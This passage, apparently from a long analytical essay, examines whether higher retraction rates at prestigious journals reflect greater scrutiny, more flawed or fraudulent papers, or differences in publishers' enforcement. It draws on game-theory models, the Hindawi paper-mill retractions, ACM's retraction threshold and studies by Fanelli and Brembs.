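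Twitter posts about the retracted papers were also more critical than posts about the controls. Defenders take this as a sign that some of the additional readers were checking the work in the way that leads to retractions. But critical posts could equally mean that the papers had more visible faults. News outlets also favour surprising results, so this study, like studies of citations, cannot separate the effect of being noticed from the effect of making a risky claim.

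### Whether rising retractions reflect better policing

Fanelli argued that scrutiny had improved, relying mainly on the Web of Science, which had about 304,000 correction notices, 2,294 of them retractions. From 1980 the frequency of retractions rose by about 20% a year, with no matching rise in errata. He reasoned that if scientists were cutting more corners, minor errors should have increased at least as fast as serious ones.

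He also found that many more journals had begun to retract papers. Between 1992 and 2012, the share of journals issuing retractions grew nearly 25 times as fast as the share issuing corrections. Among journals that retracted anything, the average number of retractions per journal rose by less than 1% a year. Fanelli considered this average a powerful test, because he expected growing misconduct to give each journal more cases.

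The test is much weaker than it seems, because most journals retract nothing in a typical year. If retractions occurred at random, with an average of 0.01 per journal per year, about 1% of journals would have a retraction in a given year, and those journals would average 1.005 each. If misconduct then increased tenfold and retractions increased with it, about 9.5% of journals would have a retraction, but those journals would still average only 1.05. More misconduct alone would therefore produce the pattern Fanelli found, in which the number of retracting journals rises sharply while retractions per retracting journal barely change.

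Fanelli's comparison with errata is more informative but not conclusive. A scientist who invents data has little reason to publish an erratum, so fraud could increase while errata stayed level. Fanelli did not read the correction notices, and he accepted that the kinds of errors they reported could have changed.

Fanelli's remaining evidence comes from the US Office of Research Integrity. Queries and allegations nearly doubled between 1994 and 2011, but the share of the office's investigations that ended in a finding of misconduct did not rise. This could be because people had become readier to report suspicions, or because the office could handle only a limited number of cases and chose the strongest. Fanelli acknowledged that limited capacity might have affected the figures.

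In his reply on Retraction Watch, Ferric Fang pointed to a nearly tenfold rise in the percentage of articles retracted for fraud or suspected fraud. Better detection would also raise that percentage, and the figure he was disputing has the same weakness. The trend has since become harder to interpret because a few journals can now dominate any average. In April 2025 a single Sage journal retracted nearly 700 articles, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*.

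Fanelli suggested that high-impact journals retract more papers because they are more likely to have clear policies on misconduct, an explanation he considered simple and neglected. This is a version of the enforcement explanation and does not involve readership. Even if he was right about the trend, his evidence supports the general idea that retraction rates depend on how well the system catches bad papers, but not the specific claim that prestigious journals have higher rates because they have more readers.

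### Why a reader would bother to check

Checking a paper takes much more work than reading it, because it may mean requesting the raw data or repeating the experiment. In *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct*, Lacetera and Zirulia (2011) used game theory to work out when a reader would make the effort. In their model, a scientist chooses either a radical project, which could produce a major discovery, or an incremental one. Only the scientist knows whether the project succeeds. If it fails, the scientist can give up or fake a success. If a journal publishes the paper, a reader decides whether to check it. The model leaves out honest mistakes and assumes that a check always exposes a fake.

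Exposing a fake brings the reader a reward *G*, such as a publication of her own. Leaving the paper alone brings her *W*, the value to her of the apparent discovery, which is negative if the author is a competitor. Checking costs *k*. If a project succeeds with probability *s* and scientists fake every failure, a published paper has a 1 − *s* chance of being fake, so checking is worthwhile only if

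**(1 − s)(G − W) > k**

If this condition does not hold, nobody checks and scientists fake every failed project. Otherwise, in equilibrium, scientists fake some of their failures and readers check some of the papers. Readers do not check every paper, because scientists would then stop cheating and there would be nothing to find. The probability of a check is *B*/(*B* + *g*), where *B* is the scientist's benefit from publishing and *g* is the loss from being exposed. Readers therefore check more often when scientists have more to gain from cheating.

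Lacetera and Zirulia illustrate this with a numerical example. In one version, the reward for radical work is so much larger that the scientist chooses it. In the other, the reward for incremental work is nearly as large, and the scientist chooses incremental work. The table gives the results, some of them calculated here from the example's numbers.

| | Radical research | Incremental research |
|---|---|---|
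| Chance that a project ends in a published fake | 9.6% | 12% |
| Share of published papers that are fake | 32% | 60% |
| Chance that the reader checks a published paper | 56% | 0% |

A count of exposed frauds would include only radical research, even though fraud is more common in incremental research. Defenders can use this to answer the objection about surprising claims. Scientists may be less willing to fake a bold result if they know others will examine it, so prominent work could have more retractions but less fraud.

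The result depends on the example's numbers, and the percentages are not estimates of real fraud. Exposing a fake gains the reader a net 37 units in radical research but only 3 in incremental research. If the gain in incremental research were larger, readers would check that too. The model shows the attention explanation is coherent, but it assumes much of the difference in scrutiny that the explanation requires.

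For individual scientists, the model predicts the opposite. Stars succeed more often, gain less from one more paper and have more reputation to lose, so readers trust them and do not check. Stars can then fake results more often than average scientists and are less likely to be caught. Lacetera and Zirulia mention the psychologists Cyril Burt and Bruno Bettelheim, whose frauds came to light only after their deaths. Scientists began to doubt the "defensive enzymes" of the biochemist Emil Abderhalden in the 1920s, but nobody showed that the work was fraudulent until 1998. These few cases cannot show how often famous scientists escape detection, but they do show that fame can reduce scrutiny of a paper as well as increase it. Furman and colleagues may have found no effect of author prominence because the two effects roughly cancel out.

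A large readership can even discourage checking if each person leaves it to someone else, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose all readers benefit equally when anyone exposes a bad paper, and the effort of checking offsets half of the checker's benefit. If two readers decide independently, the chance that neither checks is 25% in equilibrium, where neither would do better by changing strategy. With ten readers, the chance that nobody checks rises to 46%.

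This example leaves out some of the reasons real readers have to check a paper. Whoever exposes a famous fraud may get most of the credit, and scientists often find flaws by accident when they try to use a result in their own work. More readers would make such discoveries more likely. The attention explanation is therefore strongest for papers that other researchers build on directly, and weaker for papers they mostly cite in passing.

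*Above a Swamp*, a later paper by Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia, models criticism as work that takes effort, as discovery does. Some low-quality science survives in every equilibrium of their basic model, and a field where nobody has exposed any may be one where nobody checks. The two models differ on the effects of pressure to publish. In the earlier one, a larger reward for publishing leads readers to check more. In the later one, reducing the pressure would not improve the quality of research but would raise the share of low-quality papers that scientists identify.

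Fanelli advised scientists to be suspicious of journals and fields that rarely retract papers, although some of them may publish few bad ones.

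## The case that prominent work contains more errors

Prominent work may contain more serious defects because the most prestigious journals reject most submissions. That selectiveness gives scientists reasons to hurry, exaggerate or invent results. It may also lead editors towards the papers most likely to be wrong, even though it should let them choose the best.

### The rewards of a top paper

A paper in a leading journal can help its author win a grant or a permanent academic post. Ferric Fang thought these rewards might explain some of the fraud in such journals, Corbyn reported in *Misconduct Is the Main Cause of Retractions in Life-Sciences Journals* (2012). But Fang left open whether leading journals have more retractions for fraud because people check them more closely or because they attract more fraudsters. A year earlier, he and Casadevall had attributed the link between impact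 factor and retraction rates partly to closer scrutiny, according to Times Higher Education's *High-profile titles lead the field in number of retractions*.

A simple condition captures the argument about rewards. Suppose a faked paper brings its author a benefit *B*, the chance of exposure is *d*, and exposure costs the author *L*. Cheating then pays if

**B > d × L**

Publishing in a top journal raises *B*, but it also raises *d* if more people examine the paper. A paper worth five times as much to a career is more tempting to fake only if the chance of exposure rises less than fivefold. As in Lacetera and Zirulia's model, close scrutiny can deter fraud, so if prominent papers do get more attention, that partly weakens the case that they contain more errors.

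Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) found in *The Retraction Penalty* that after a retraction, citations to each of the author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with closely matched papers. The loss affected papers up to ten years old, but it disappeared when authors had reported the error themselves. A drop of this size is small compared with the benefit of a permanent job, but exposure can have much worse consequences. According to Retraction Watch, the American Society for Microbiology banned Naoki Mori from publishing in its journals for ten years.

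Nearly every scientist would benefit from a paper in a top journal, yet a few groups account for much of the known fraud. Corbyn reported that in Fang and colleagues' data, 38 research groups, each with at least five retractions, produced 44% of the papers linked to fraud or suspected fraud. In *Deep impact*, Brembs, Button and Munafò (2013) suggest that rewards may also act slowly, by changing who stays in science. Institutions that hire people for their papers in top journals may be choosing scientists who market their work well over those who do it carefully. Brembs and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for rising misconduct, but they did not measure the effect.

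If career rewards were the main cause, retractions for misconduct should be more concentrated in prestigious journals than retractions for honest error. The evidence is mixed. Brembs and colleagues cite work by Steen in which journal rank predicted retractions for fraud but not for other reasons. But in the later study by Fang and colleagues, impact factor explained about as much of the variation in retractions for error as for fraud.

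*Retractions in Rheumatology*, which covers 381 retracted papers, found a small difference in the opposite direction. Papers with errors but no misconduct appeared in journals with a median impact factor of 3.3, compared with 2.9 for papers with misconduct. Few of these journals are famous, so the result is weak evidence about Nature or The Lancet. The most common forms of misconduct also included fake or suspect peer review, which is more typical of paper mills than of scientists aiming for a top journal.

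### The preference for surprising results

Leading journals want results that are new and surprising, and such results are more likely to be false even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose that a statistical test has a 5% chance of giving a positive result when a hypothesis is false (the false-positive rate) and an 80% chance when it is true (the test's power). If *t* is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the share of positive findings that are false is

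**0.05(1 − t) / [0.05(1 − t) + 0.8t]**

The table applies this to 1,000 hypotheses.

| True hypotheses | True positives | False positives | Share of positive findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 25/425 = 6% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 45/125 = 36% |

Surprising findings come from hypotheses that looked unlikely beforehand, so a journal that prefers surprising findings selects ones more like those in the bottom row.

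Some evidence suggests that top journals do choose this way. Brembs and colleagues describe a study in which clinical trials with more novel results tended to appear in higher-ranked journals, although the correlation was weak. They also plot studies of a possible link between alcoholism and DRD2, a gene for a dopamine receptor. The early studies reported larger effects than the later ones and appeared in journals with higher impact factors. We would expect this pattern if leading journals published striking first results and less prestigious ones published the disappointing attempts to repeat them.

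Journals rarely retract honest false positives, so this preference raises the retraction rate only if it also brings in more fabricated papers or serious blunders. A contaminated sample or a coding mistake, for example, can produce an unexpected effect.

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 papers submitted to a leading journal have a serious defect of this kind. The journal accepts 8% of the sound papers but 24% of the defective ones, because their results look more striking. It therefore publishes 792 sound papers and 24 defective ones, and the share with a serious defect rises from 1% of submissions to 2.9% of published papers. This assumes that striking results impress editors and reviewers more than they raise suspicion. If editors and reviewers rejected startling claims more readily than ordinary ones, the share among published papers would be below 1%.

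Björn Brembs, a neurobiologist and prominent critic of journal rankings, thinks that reviewers at top journals are too lenient. In a 2015 blog post, Brembs gave rejection rates of 92% for all submissions and 60% for those that get past the editors, which implies that editors send about one in five submissions to reviewers. The rejection rate would drop in much the same way at any journal whose editors first removed the weakest papers, so these figures are not evidence of leniency.

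### Races to publish first

Honest scientists may also do worse work on important questions because they fear that someone else will publish first. In structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, projects that finish second are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers receive 21% fewer citations (Kellogg Insight, 2025).

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models how the pressure to finish first affects the quality of research. In the model, scientists who spend longer on a project improve it but run a greater risk that a rival will finish first. Important projects attract more rivals, so scientists finish them sooner and do them less well.

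They tested the model on 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where most journals require structural biologists to deposit their results. Each was the first structure of its protein in the archive. Their quality index combines three measures: the level of detail in the X-ray data, how well the proposed structure fits data the scientists had set aside as a check, and how many of its bond angles are unrealistic. The archive calculates or validates these measures for every structure, so they can't be affected by how much attention a paper gets from readers.

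Hill and Stein measured a project's importance by predicting its citations from facts that scientists knew before starting it, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

| Outcome | Less promising projects | Difference for more promising projects |
|---|---|---|
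| Chance of a race between teams | About 6% | 3.8 percentage points higher |
| Time from collecting X-ray data to deposit | About 1.8 years | About 2.5 months shorter |
| Quality index | – | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores usually vary, so a gap of 0.7 is substantial. Important proteins might be harder to work out, but adjusting for a protein's size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only about 10%. The pattern also held among projects led by the same scientist and among papers in the same journal.

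Hill and Stein also compared structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that map a wide variety of proteins, with other scientists. The structural-genomics groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for the other scientists, and had less reason to race. On the least promising proteins, both groups did work of similar quality. Quality fell as proteins became more promising, but it fell 0.4 standard deviations further among the other scientists. Hill and Stein prefer this lower figure as an estimate of the effect of competition because it excludes the effect of any difficulty both groups faced.

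They also ran a survey experiment, in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and varied the description at random. Those who expected to publish in a top journal put the chance of a rival team at 72%, compared with 57% for those who expected a mid-ranked one. When the description made a rival very likely, respondents planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17, and they scored 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks. Scientists in most other fields also planned to work faster and check less when they expected competition. But a project's importance affected expected competition most in structural biology, so the decline in quality is probably smaller elsewhere.

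A low-quality protein structure is not normally a reason to retract a paper, so these results are only indirect evidence about retractions. Later teams closed about 75% of the quality gap by depositing new structures of the same proteins, and the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to appear. A count of retractions and corrections would not include these new structures.

Rushing could still affect the worst papers more than the average one. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution and that only papers more than 3 standard deviations below the average, or 0.13% of them, are bad enough to retract. If competition lowers the whole distribution by 0.4 standard deviations, that share rises to 0.47%, about three and a half times as many. This assumes that the worst papers are extreme cases of ordinary carelessness, which is more plausible for serious mistakes than for fraud.

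### Retractions at low-ranked journals

Brembs argues that scrutiny explains little of the link between prestige and retractions. One of his reasons is that most retractions come from low-ranked journals, some of which have high retraction rates, so people evidently examine their papers and the journals are willing to act. In his 2015 post, he took this as a sign that top journals do not receive much more scrutiny than others.

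But the attention explanation requires only that prestigious journals receive more scrutiny, not that other journals receive none. Lower-ranked journals publish so many more papers that they could account for most retractions even if readers were much less likely to catch a flawed paper there. Brembs (2018) largely conceded this point in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, writing that the data can show only that scrutiny is not an all-or-nothing effect.

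### Journal rank, citations and retractions

Brembs also compared retractions with citations. Journal rank explains nearly 80% of the variation in retractions but only about 20% of the variation in citations. If top journals had more retractions because more people read them, he reasoned, they should have more citations for the same reason. The link with rank should even be stronger for citations, because citing a paper is easier than forcing a retraction and makes the citing scientist's own field look more important. He concluded that scrutiny has a relatively minor effect on retractions, if any.

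These percentages are values of *r*², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Brembs and colleagues took them from two very different kinds of data. The figure for retractions, 0.77, is based on Fang and Casadevall's retraction index, so each data point is a whole journal, and there are only 17. The figure for citations is based on *The weakening relationship between the Impact Factor and papers' citations* (Lozano, Larivière and Gingras, 2012), which pairs the citations each paper received over two years with the impact factor of its journal. Each data point is therefore a single paper, and there are millions of them.

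Group averages usually correlate more strongly than individual cases, because averaging removes the variation within each group. Here is an invented example with three journals of four papers each.

| Journal | Impact factor | Citations to each paper | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0, 1, 1, 6 | 2 |
| Y | 4 | 1, 2, 4, 9 | 4 |
| Z | 6 | 2, 4, 5, 13 | 6 |

The averages match the impact factors exactly, so across the three journals *r*² is 1. Across the 12 papers it is only 0.20. The squared differences between the papers' citations and the overall average of 4 add up to 162, and differences between the journals account for just 32 of that. If larger journals count for more in the averages, the general rule is

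**r² for single papers = r² for journal averages × share of the total variation that lies between journals**

Journal rank can appear to explain 20% or 100% of the variation in citations to the same 12 papers, depending on the unit of analysis. To compare citations with retractions, we have to use the same unit for both.

At the level of whole journals, citations correlate with rank at least as strongly as retractions do. A journal's impact factor is an average of citations, so it must correlate almost perfectly with average citations over the same period. Brembs and colleagues also mention a sample of 100 journals in which impact factor correlated very strongly with median citations.

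Across individual papers, journal rank is linked far more strongly to citations than to retractions. Suppose that half of all papers appear in journals that retract 1.5 papers per 1,000, that the other half appear in journals that retract 0.5 per 1,000, and that impact factor perfectly predicts which journals are which. Then *r*² would be 1 across journals but about 0.00025 across papers, because almost no paper in either group is retracted. Journal rank would explain 0.025% of the variation in retractions among papers, whereas it explains about 20% of the variation in citations. In Mohasel Arjomandi's study, journals later retracted 0.041% of papers, which is lower than either rate in this example, and rarer retractions would make *r*² smaller still.

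Brembs's comparison therefore doesn't count against the attention explanation, but correcting it doesn't support that explanation either, because impact factor is calculated from citations and retractions are much rarer than citations. His figure for retractions is also unusually high. In the larger study by Fang and colleagues, which also used whole journals, impact factor explained only about 10% of the variation in the number of retractions for fraud or error.

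Even if the two figures were comparable, the argument would have a problem, because Brembs and colleagues describe journal rank as about as strongly linked to citations as to unreliable research. If a link of that strength is too weak for visibility to explain the retractions, it is also too weak for unreliability to explain them. In 2013 they accepted that lower reliability probably could not account for the whole correlation between rank and retractions, and that visibility might contribute. Brembs has since given scrutiny a smaller role.

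Lozano and colleagues found that the link between a journal's impact factor and its papers' citations had weakened since about 1990, as scientists began to find papers by searching online instead of reading whole journals. Of the most cited 5% of papers, 55% appeared outside the top 5% of journals in 1990 and 62% in 2009. These data suggest a better test of whether attention drives retractions. If it does, and attention now depends less on the journal, then the link between journal rank and retraction rates should have weakened too. This test would compare the same kind of data over time, though changes in publishers' willingness to retract would make the result hard to interpret.

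In his January 2026 post *Retraction data are still useless*, Brembs again judged scrutiny an unlikely explanation and drew a parallel with authors' sex. Papers with male corresponding authors have higher retraction rates, which some men have also attributed to closer scrutiny. Brembs thinks women's papers are better because they have to meet a higher standard before publication. He cites Nature's finding that it rejects more work by women, and a study of more than 36.5 million biomedical articles in which median review time was 7.4% to 14.6% longer for women's papers.

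Longer review is not necessarily stricter, and neither finding measures how closely readers examine a paper after publication. The parallel also does not fit well with Brembs's view of journals. If a higher standard makes women's papers more reliable, the high standards of selective journals should make the papers they publish more reliable too, unless their reviewers really are lenient or the pressures on authors outweigh the benefit.

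Brembs relies mainly on studies that directly measure the quality of methods in unretracted papers. He does not base his case on retractions, which he considers nearly useless for comparing the quality of journals.

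## The case that retractions record who investigates and who acts

A flawed paper stays in the literature until a publisher decides to retract it, no matter how bad it is or how many people have read it. According to the enforcement explanation, retraction counts mainly reflect those decisions and organised searches that can find hundreds of bad papers at once.

### Differences between publishers

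Oppenlaender's data, which run from 1997 to early 2026, cover the nine publishers with the most retractions and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists.

| Publisher | Retractions | Per 10,000 publications | Median days to retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.02 | 480 |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 283.77 | 651 |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 26.82 | 1,568 |
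| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.70 | 41 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.06 | 643 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 6.50 | 758 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 6.21 | 940 |
| ACM | 354 | 5.65 | 189 |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 5.46 | 818 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 3.97 | 558 |

Hindawi, an open-access publisher, has a retraction rate 80 times Elsevier's. The rate for IOS Press is unreliable. In Oppenlaender's data, authors in China have about 40 IOS Press publications but more than 1,000 IOS Press retractions, so the publication count must omit many journal articles. Without these two publishers, the highest rate is about seven times the lowest.

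Publishers also differ in the kind of notice they issue. Expressions of concern make up 27% of SAGE's entries in the retraction database, whereas IEEE has one expression of concern and more than 10,000 retractions. Elsevier accounts for 86 of the 98 reinstatements of retracted papers.

In Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds* (2026), Oppenlaender attributed the gaps to "different editorial cultures and detection strategies, not just different levels of misconduct". The rates alone cannot establish this, because nobody knows how many bad papers each publisher has. The publishers also cover different subjects, with PLoS publishing mostly biology and medicine and IEEE mostly engineering. The histories of individual publishers are more informative.

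### A high threshold at ACM

ACM's overall retraction rate looks ordinary, but 98.3% of its 354 retractions came from one incident. In the third quarter of 2021 it retracted 347 papers, nearly all from two sets of conference proceedings with compromised peer review. The other seven retractions amount to about one per 90,000 publications, and Elsevier's rate is 35 times higher. ACM's digital library opened in 1997, yet its first recorded retraction dates from 2020. Seven of the ten most common reasons for retraction, including plagiarism and concerns about data, do not appear in its record.

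Of three possible explanations, Oppenlaender favours the one that ACM demands more proof before retracting a paper. ACM's authors come from much the same fields as IEEE's and face similar pressures, which makes it less likely that ACM publishes less bad work. Nor does poor detection seem a sufficient explanation, since it should still have led to a few retractions for plagiarism in over 20 years. ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", whereas COPE asks for clear evidence that findings are unreliable. Evidence that a conference was corrupted can easily meet ACM's standard, but the evidence in a disputed plagiarism case may not.

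ACM does find misconduct, but an upheld complaint need not lead to a retraction. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 376 complaints received in the financial years 2017 to 2025. ACM upheld 115 of them, dismissed 95, found no violation in 68 and had yet to resolve 98. Some complaints concern submissions that ACM can reject, and it also bans offenders from publishing, in one case for 25 years. The update mentions a paper that ACM retracted because it used a former student's thesis work without credit. Oppenlaender's data include no such retraction at ACM, so the public database may be incomplete.

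Oppenlaender also criticises ACM for moving removed works to a non-public archive, where outsiders cannot see what it has removed or why. Scott Delman, ACM's director of publications, told Retraction Watch that removed articles keep a citation page and a notice of removal. He confirmed the "extremely high" threshold and said ACM is investigating well over 100 allegations at any given time. A small group of volunteers handles them, and cases can take a year or more, according to Retraction Watch's *Computer science society creates new research integrity role to address case backlog*. A shortage of investigators may therefore explain ACM's low count as much as its standard of proof does.

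### The Hindawi clean-up

Hindawi charged authors to publish. It attracted them with fast publication and special issues, which are collections of papers on one theme, usually edited by outside guests. Wiley bought the company in 2021 for $298 million, according to HEPI's *Trouble at paper mill*. Paper mills had found they could get fake papers into the special issues. Retraction Watch reported that a professor had used a former student's name and email account to edit special issues of two journals.

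Hindawi's integrity staff found the first large group of papers by examining their peer reviews. They noticed identical text in different reviews, reviewers who finished extremely quickly and a few people who reviewed a great many papers (Retraction Watch, *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers*, 2022). In September 2022 the publisher announced 511 retractions across 16 journals. It then stopped publishing special issues for three months, which cost $9 million in revenue.

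The following March, Clarivate removed 19 Hindawi journals from the Web of Science, its index of journals. In April Wiley announced about 1,200 more retractions, and Hindawi later closed four journals. By December, Hindawi had retracted over 8,000 papers that year. Wiley estimated the lost revenue for the financial year at $35–40 million and decided to drop the Hindawi name.

Hindawi issued more than 11,000 of its retractions between late 2022 and early 2024. It issued fewer than 500 in all other years, or at most about 14 per 10,000 publications, which is below the rates at IEEE and PLoS. A comparison of publishers in early 2022 would probably not have singled out Hindawi, although many of the bad papers were already in print. Its rate rose sharply because it began to search for them.

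Hindawi has retracted about 3% of everything it published, and a publisher with few fake papers could not reach that figure however hard it searched. Hindawi's case therefore supports the error explanation as well as the enforcement explanation. The wave of retractions occurred at Hindawi because it had published so many bad papers, and the investigation determined when it occurred.

Oppenlaender links the wave to Wiley's takeover of Hindawi, which the study dates to January 2023. But Wiley had owned Hindawi since 2021, so the change of owner did not bring immediate action. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Addressing paper mills and a way forward for journal security* (2023), Wiley blamed "sophisticated paper mill activity". *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, a critical history of the affair, argues that the signs were obvious and that outsiders had published reports of them before either company noticed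 the problem. If so, a slow response to those reports caused part of the delay.

SAGE bought IOS Press in 2023, and one of the journals it acquired has since had more than 1,500 retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *A new journal record*. New owners may be more willing to expose problems that arose before they took over. But these are only two cases, and takeovers that lead to no retractions do not make the news.

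### Suspected fakes that remain in print

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, combined several expert lists of suspected paper-mill products. They found 29,956 of the listed papers in a large publication database, and journals had retracted 8,589 of these, or 28.7%. The researchers expect the final share to be only about 25%. The number of suspected papers has been doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of retracted papers doubles every 3.3 years.

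They also examined 2,213 papers that PubPeer commenters had linked to one another through duplicated images. When the same image appears in papers about different experiments, at least some of those experiments cannot have happened as described. Journals had retracted 34.1% of these papers.

Somebody had already identified every paper in both groups, so these percentages are rough estimates of the action rate for paper-mill work. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate of 400,000 paper-mill papers, and journals have retracted about 3% of that number. If journals act on 29% of the suspected papers that people identify, a rough guess at the detection rate is 10% (0.03 ÷ 0.29). Both the 3% and the 29% are uncertain, and some papers may be on the expert lists only because a journal had already retracted them.

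Most of the retractions in 2023 came in batches of more than ten, which usually means an investigator had found something linking the papers. At the journal PLOS ONE, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors who handled 1.3% of all articles but 30.2% of the retracted ones. By these figures, the journal retracted about 6% of the papers those editors accepted and 0.2% of the rest, even though all of them appeared under the same journal name and impact factor. Part of this gap arises because Richardson and colleagues selected many of the editors for their high number of retractions.

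The journal's openness made this analysis possible. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, said researchers had studied its papers partly because it names the editor of each article and allows bulk access to its data (Retraction Watch, *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’*, 2025). A publisher that hides this information is harder to investigate and may appear to have fewer problems as a result.

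IEEE's record is harder to interpret. Oppenlaender credits it with a proactive approach to retraction, which it announced in 2019. But Richardson and colleagues found a spike in large batches of IEEE retractions around 2010, long before that. For about 94% of IEEE's retractions, the notice contains little or no information, so readers cannot tell what prompted the retraction.

Outsiders can also start an organised search. *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal, began looking into a surge of submissions and requests to change authors in 2021. In 2025 its publisher marked over 1,000 articles as under investigation after an analysis led by the biomedical scientist René Aquarius. The journal retracted 119 papers in October 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026).

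### Why a publisher may not retract

Authors often resist a retraction. In Social Science Space's *Let's return to retractions being corrective, not punitive* (2024), a member of a large publisher's integrity team says that some threaten legal action, some plead that a retraction will destroy their careers, and some would rather publish a correction as long as the original article. A publisher that agrees to a correction avoids a fight, and the paper isn't counted as a retraction. Sometimes a correction is also the proper remedy. Under ACM's *Penalties for Publication Violations*, a correctable mistake in a published paper leads to a corrigendum.

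People who report problems face legal risks too. In January 2023 the software engineer Solal Pirelli published a blog post about signs of citation manipulation in the proceedings of conferences held under ACM's auspices. The chair of most of those conferences sued him, and a Swiss court convicted him of defamation in 2025. Retraction Watch reported that an appeals court has since overturned the conviction and awarded him his legal costs. Even a critic who wins may spend years in court, which could discourage others from reporting problems.

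A publisher also has a financial reason not to investigate. Hindawi's clean-up cost Wiley tens of millions of dollars, while a publisher that leaves fake papers alone keeps the fees and avoids bad publicity. Its main commercial risk is that an index will drop its journals, because many universities give credit only for papers in indexed journals. But Richardson and colleagues found that the Web of Science and Scopus, a rival index, each drop roughly 100 journals a year, about a tenth of the number that publish suspected paper-mill products.

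Many journals provide no formal way to criticise a paper. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, examined the policies of 330 journals, the 15 with the highest impact factors in each of 22 fields. They found 37% accepted no letters, commentaries or online comments criticising published work. All 15 journals in clinical medicine accepted criticism, compared with two of the 15 in mathematics.

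Journals that accept criticism often restrict it. The Lancet allowed letters of up to 250 words within two weeks of publication, and the New England Journal of Medicine allowed 175 words within three weeks. Since retractions often come years after publication, most serious defects probably emerge long after these deadlines. Hardwicke told Times Higher Education that the limits partly reflect attitudes from the days of print (*World's top journals 'limiting critiques'*).

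Published criticism is rare even where journals allow it. Hardwicke and colleagues sampled 2,066 articles from 2018 and found published critiques of 39 (1.9%). Authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques, and in 41 of those replies they said their conclusions were unchanged.

Some journals have since closed their channels for criticism. Whamond (2026), in *Post-publication reviewing*, informally compared policies at a small number of journals and found that Science had dropped its technical comments and Nature its online comments. Only one journal had added an option. These policies make it easier for a journal to leave an objection unanswered, but they do not prevent retractions, because critics can still email an editor or post on PubPeer.

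### Whether enforcement explains the link with impact factor

The enforcement explanation accounts well for sudden waves of retractions. It fits Mohasel Arjomandi's finding that a ranking of journals by past retractions lost its predictive power within four months. It may also help explain why the lowest-ranked journals have so few paper-mill retractions.

It could explain the older link with impact factor if prestigious journals are richer and have firmer policies, as Fanelli suggested. Richer journals can pay staff to investigate complaints and lawyers to deal with threats. *How Do Psychology Journals Handle Postpublication Critique?* offers some support. It compared 100 prominent psychology journals with 100 chosen at random and found that 38% of the prominent ones and 23% of the others explicitly offered an option to submit criticism. The higher rate of errata that Hauptman and colleagues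 found at leading medical journals also fits, because publishing notices about minor errors takes some effort.

But a journal's policy on letters is weak evidence of how it handles misconduct. Only one of 101 sampled articles in the prominent psychology journals had drawn a published critique, and none of the 101 in the random sample had. Leading medical journals also publish errata often, yet have some of the strictest limits on letters.

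Critics of the enforcement explanation can point out that no journal can act on more than 100% of valid complaints. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós found that 21.5% of the papers they thought deserved a notice had received one. If that is typical, a journal that acted on every valid complaint would retract at most about five times as many papers as average. If willingness to act alone explained a tenfold gap between two journals, the less active one would have to ignore at least 90% of valid complaints. To explain the gap between Hindawi and Elsevier, Elsevier would have to ignore almost 99%. Gaps this large almost certainly also reflect differences in detection or in the papers themselves.

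In Fang and colleagues' data, impact factor was linked to retractions for fraud and error but hardly at all to those for plagiarism and duplicate publication. This is another problem for the view that prestigious journals are simply readier to act, because they should then have retracted more papers of every kind. Defenders can reply that leading journals receive fewer copied papers, or reject more of them before publication, which would hide the effect of a firmer policy. But they would then be conceding that retractions also depend on the number of bad papers.

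Richardson and colleagues also compared closely related subfields of RNA biology. Errata rates were between about 1.5% and 2.5% in all of them, but retraction rates ranged from about 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to a peak of about 4% for two subfields popular with paper mills. They take the similar errata rates as a sign that scientists re-examine each subfield about equally often, in which case most of the difference in retractions must come from the papers themselves. Errata are an imperfect measure of scrutiny, though, because authors often request them and a paper mill's customers have little reason to. In the worst-affected subfields, some journals had retracted over 10% of their papers and others almost none. The mills may have avoided the journals with few retractions, or those journals may not have acted on the mills' papers.

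A comparison within one large publisher would be a better test. Elsevier owns both the prestigious Cell Press journals and many obscure ones, all with access to the same lawyers and integrity staff. If those shared resources largely determine whether a journal retracts a bad paper, the link with impact factor should be much weaker among Elsevier's journals than across the industry. If the link is just as strong, the cause is more likely to be individual editors, the number of readers or the papers themselves.

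## What checks applied equally to all papers find

Uniform inspection gives every paper in a sample the same check, so differences in readership and enforcement don't affect the results. If a check catches 60% of the defects it looks for, it will find 2.4% of papers defective in a journal where the true rate is 4%, and 1.2% in a journal where the true rate is 2%. Both results are too low, but the first is still twice the second, which matches the true rates.

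The comparison is misleading if the check works better on some journals' papers than on others, for example because their images are sharper or more of their data are public.

In his 2018 survey of such studies, Brembs concluded that papers in prestigious journals are no sounder than other papers and often less sound. The results of the individual studies are more mixed than this suggests.

### Duplicated images

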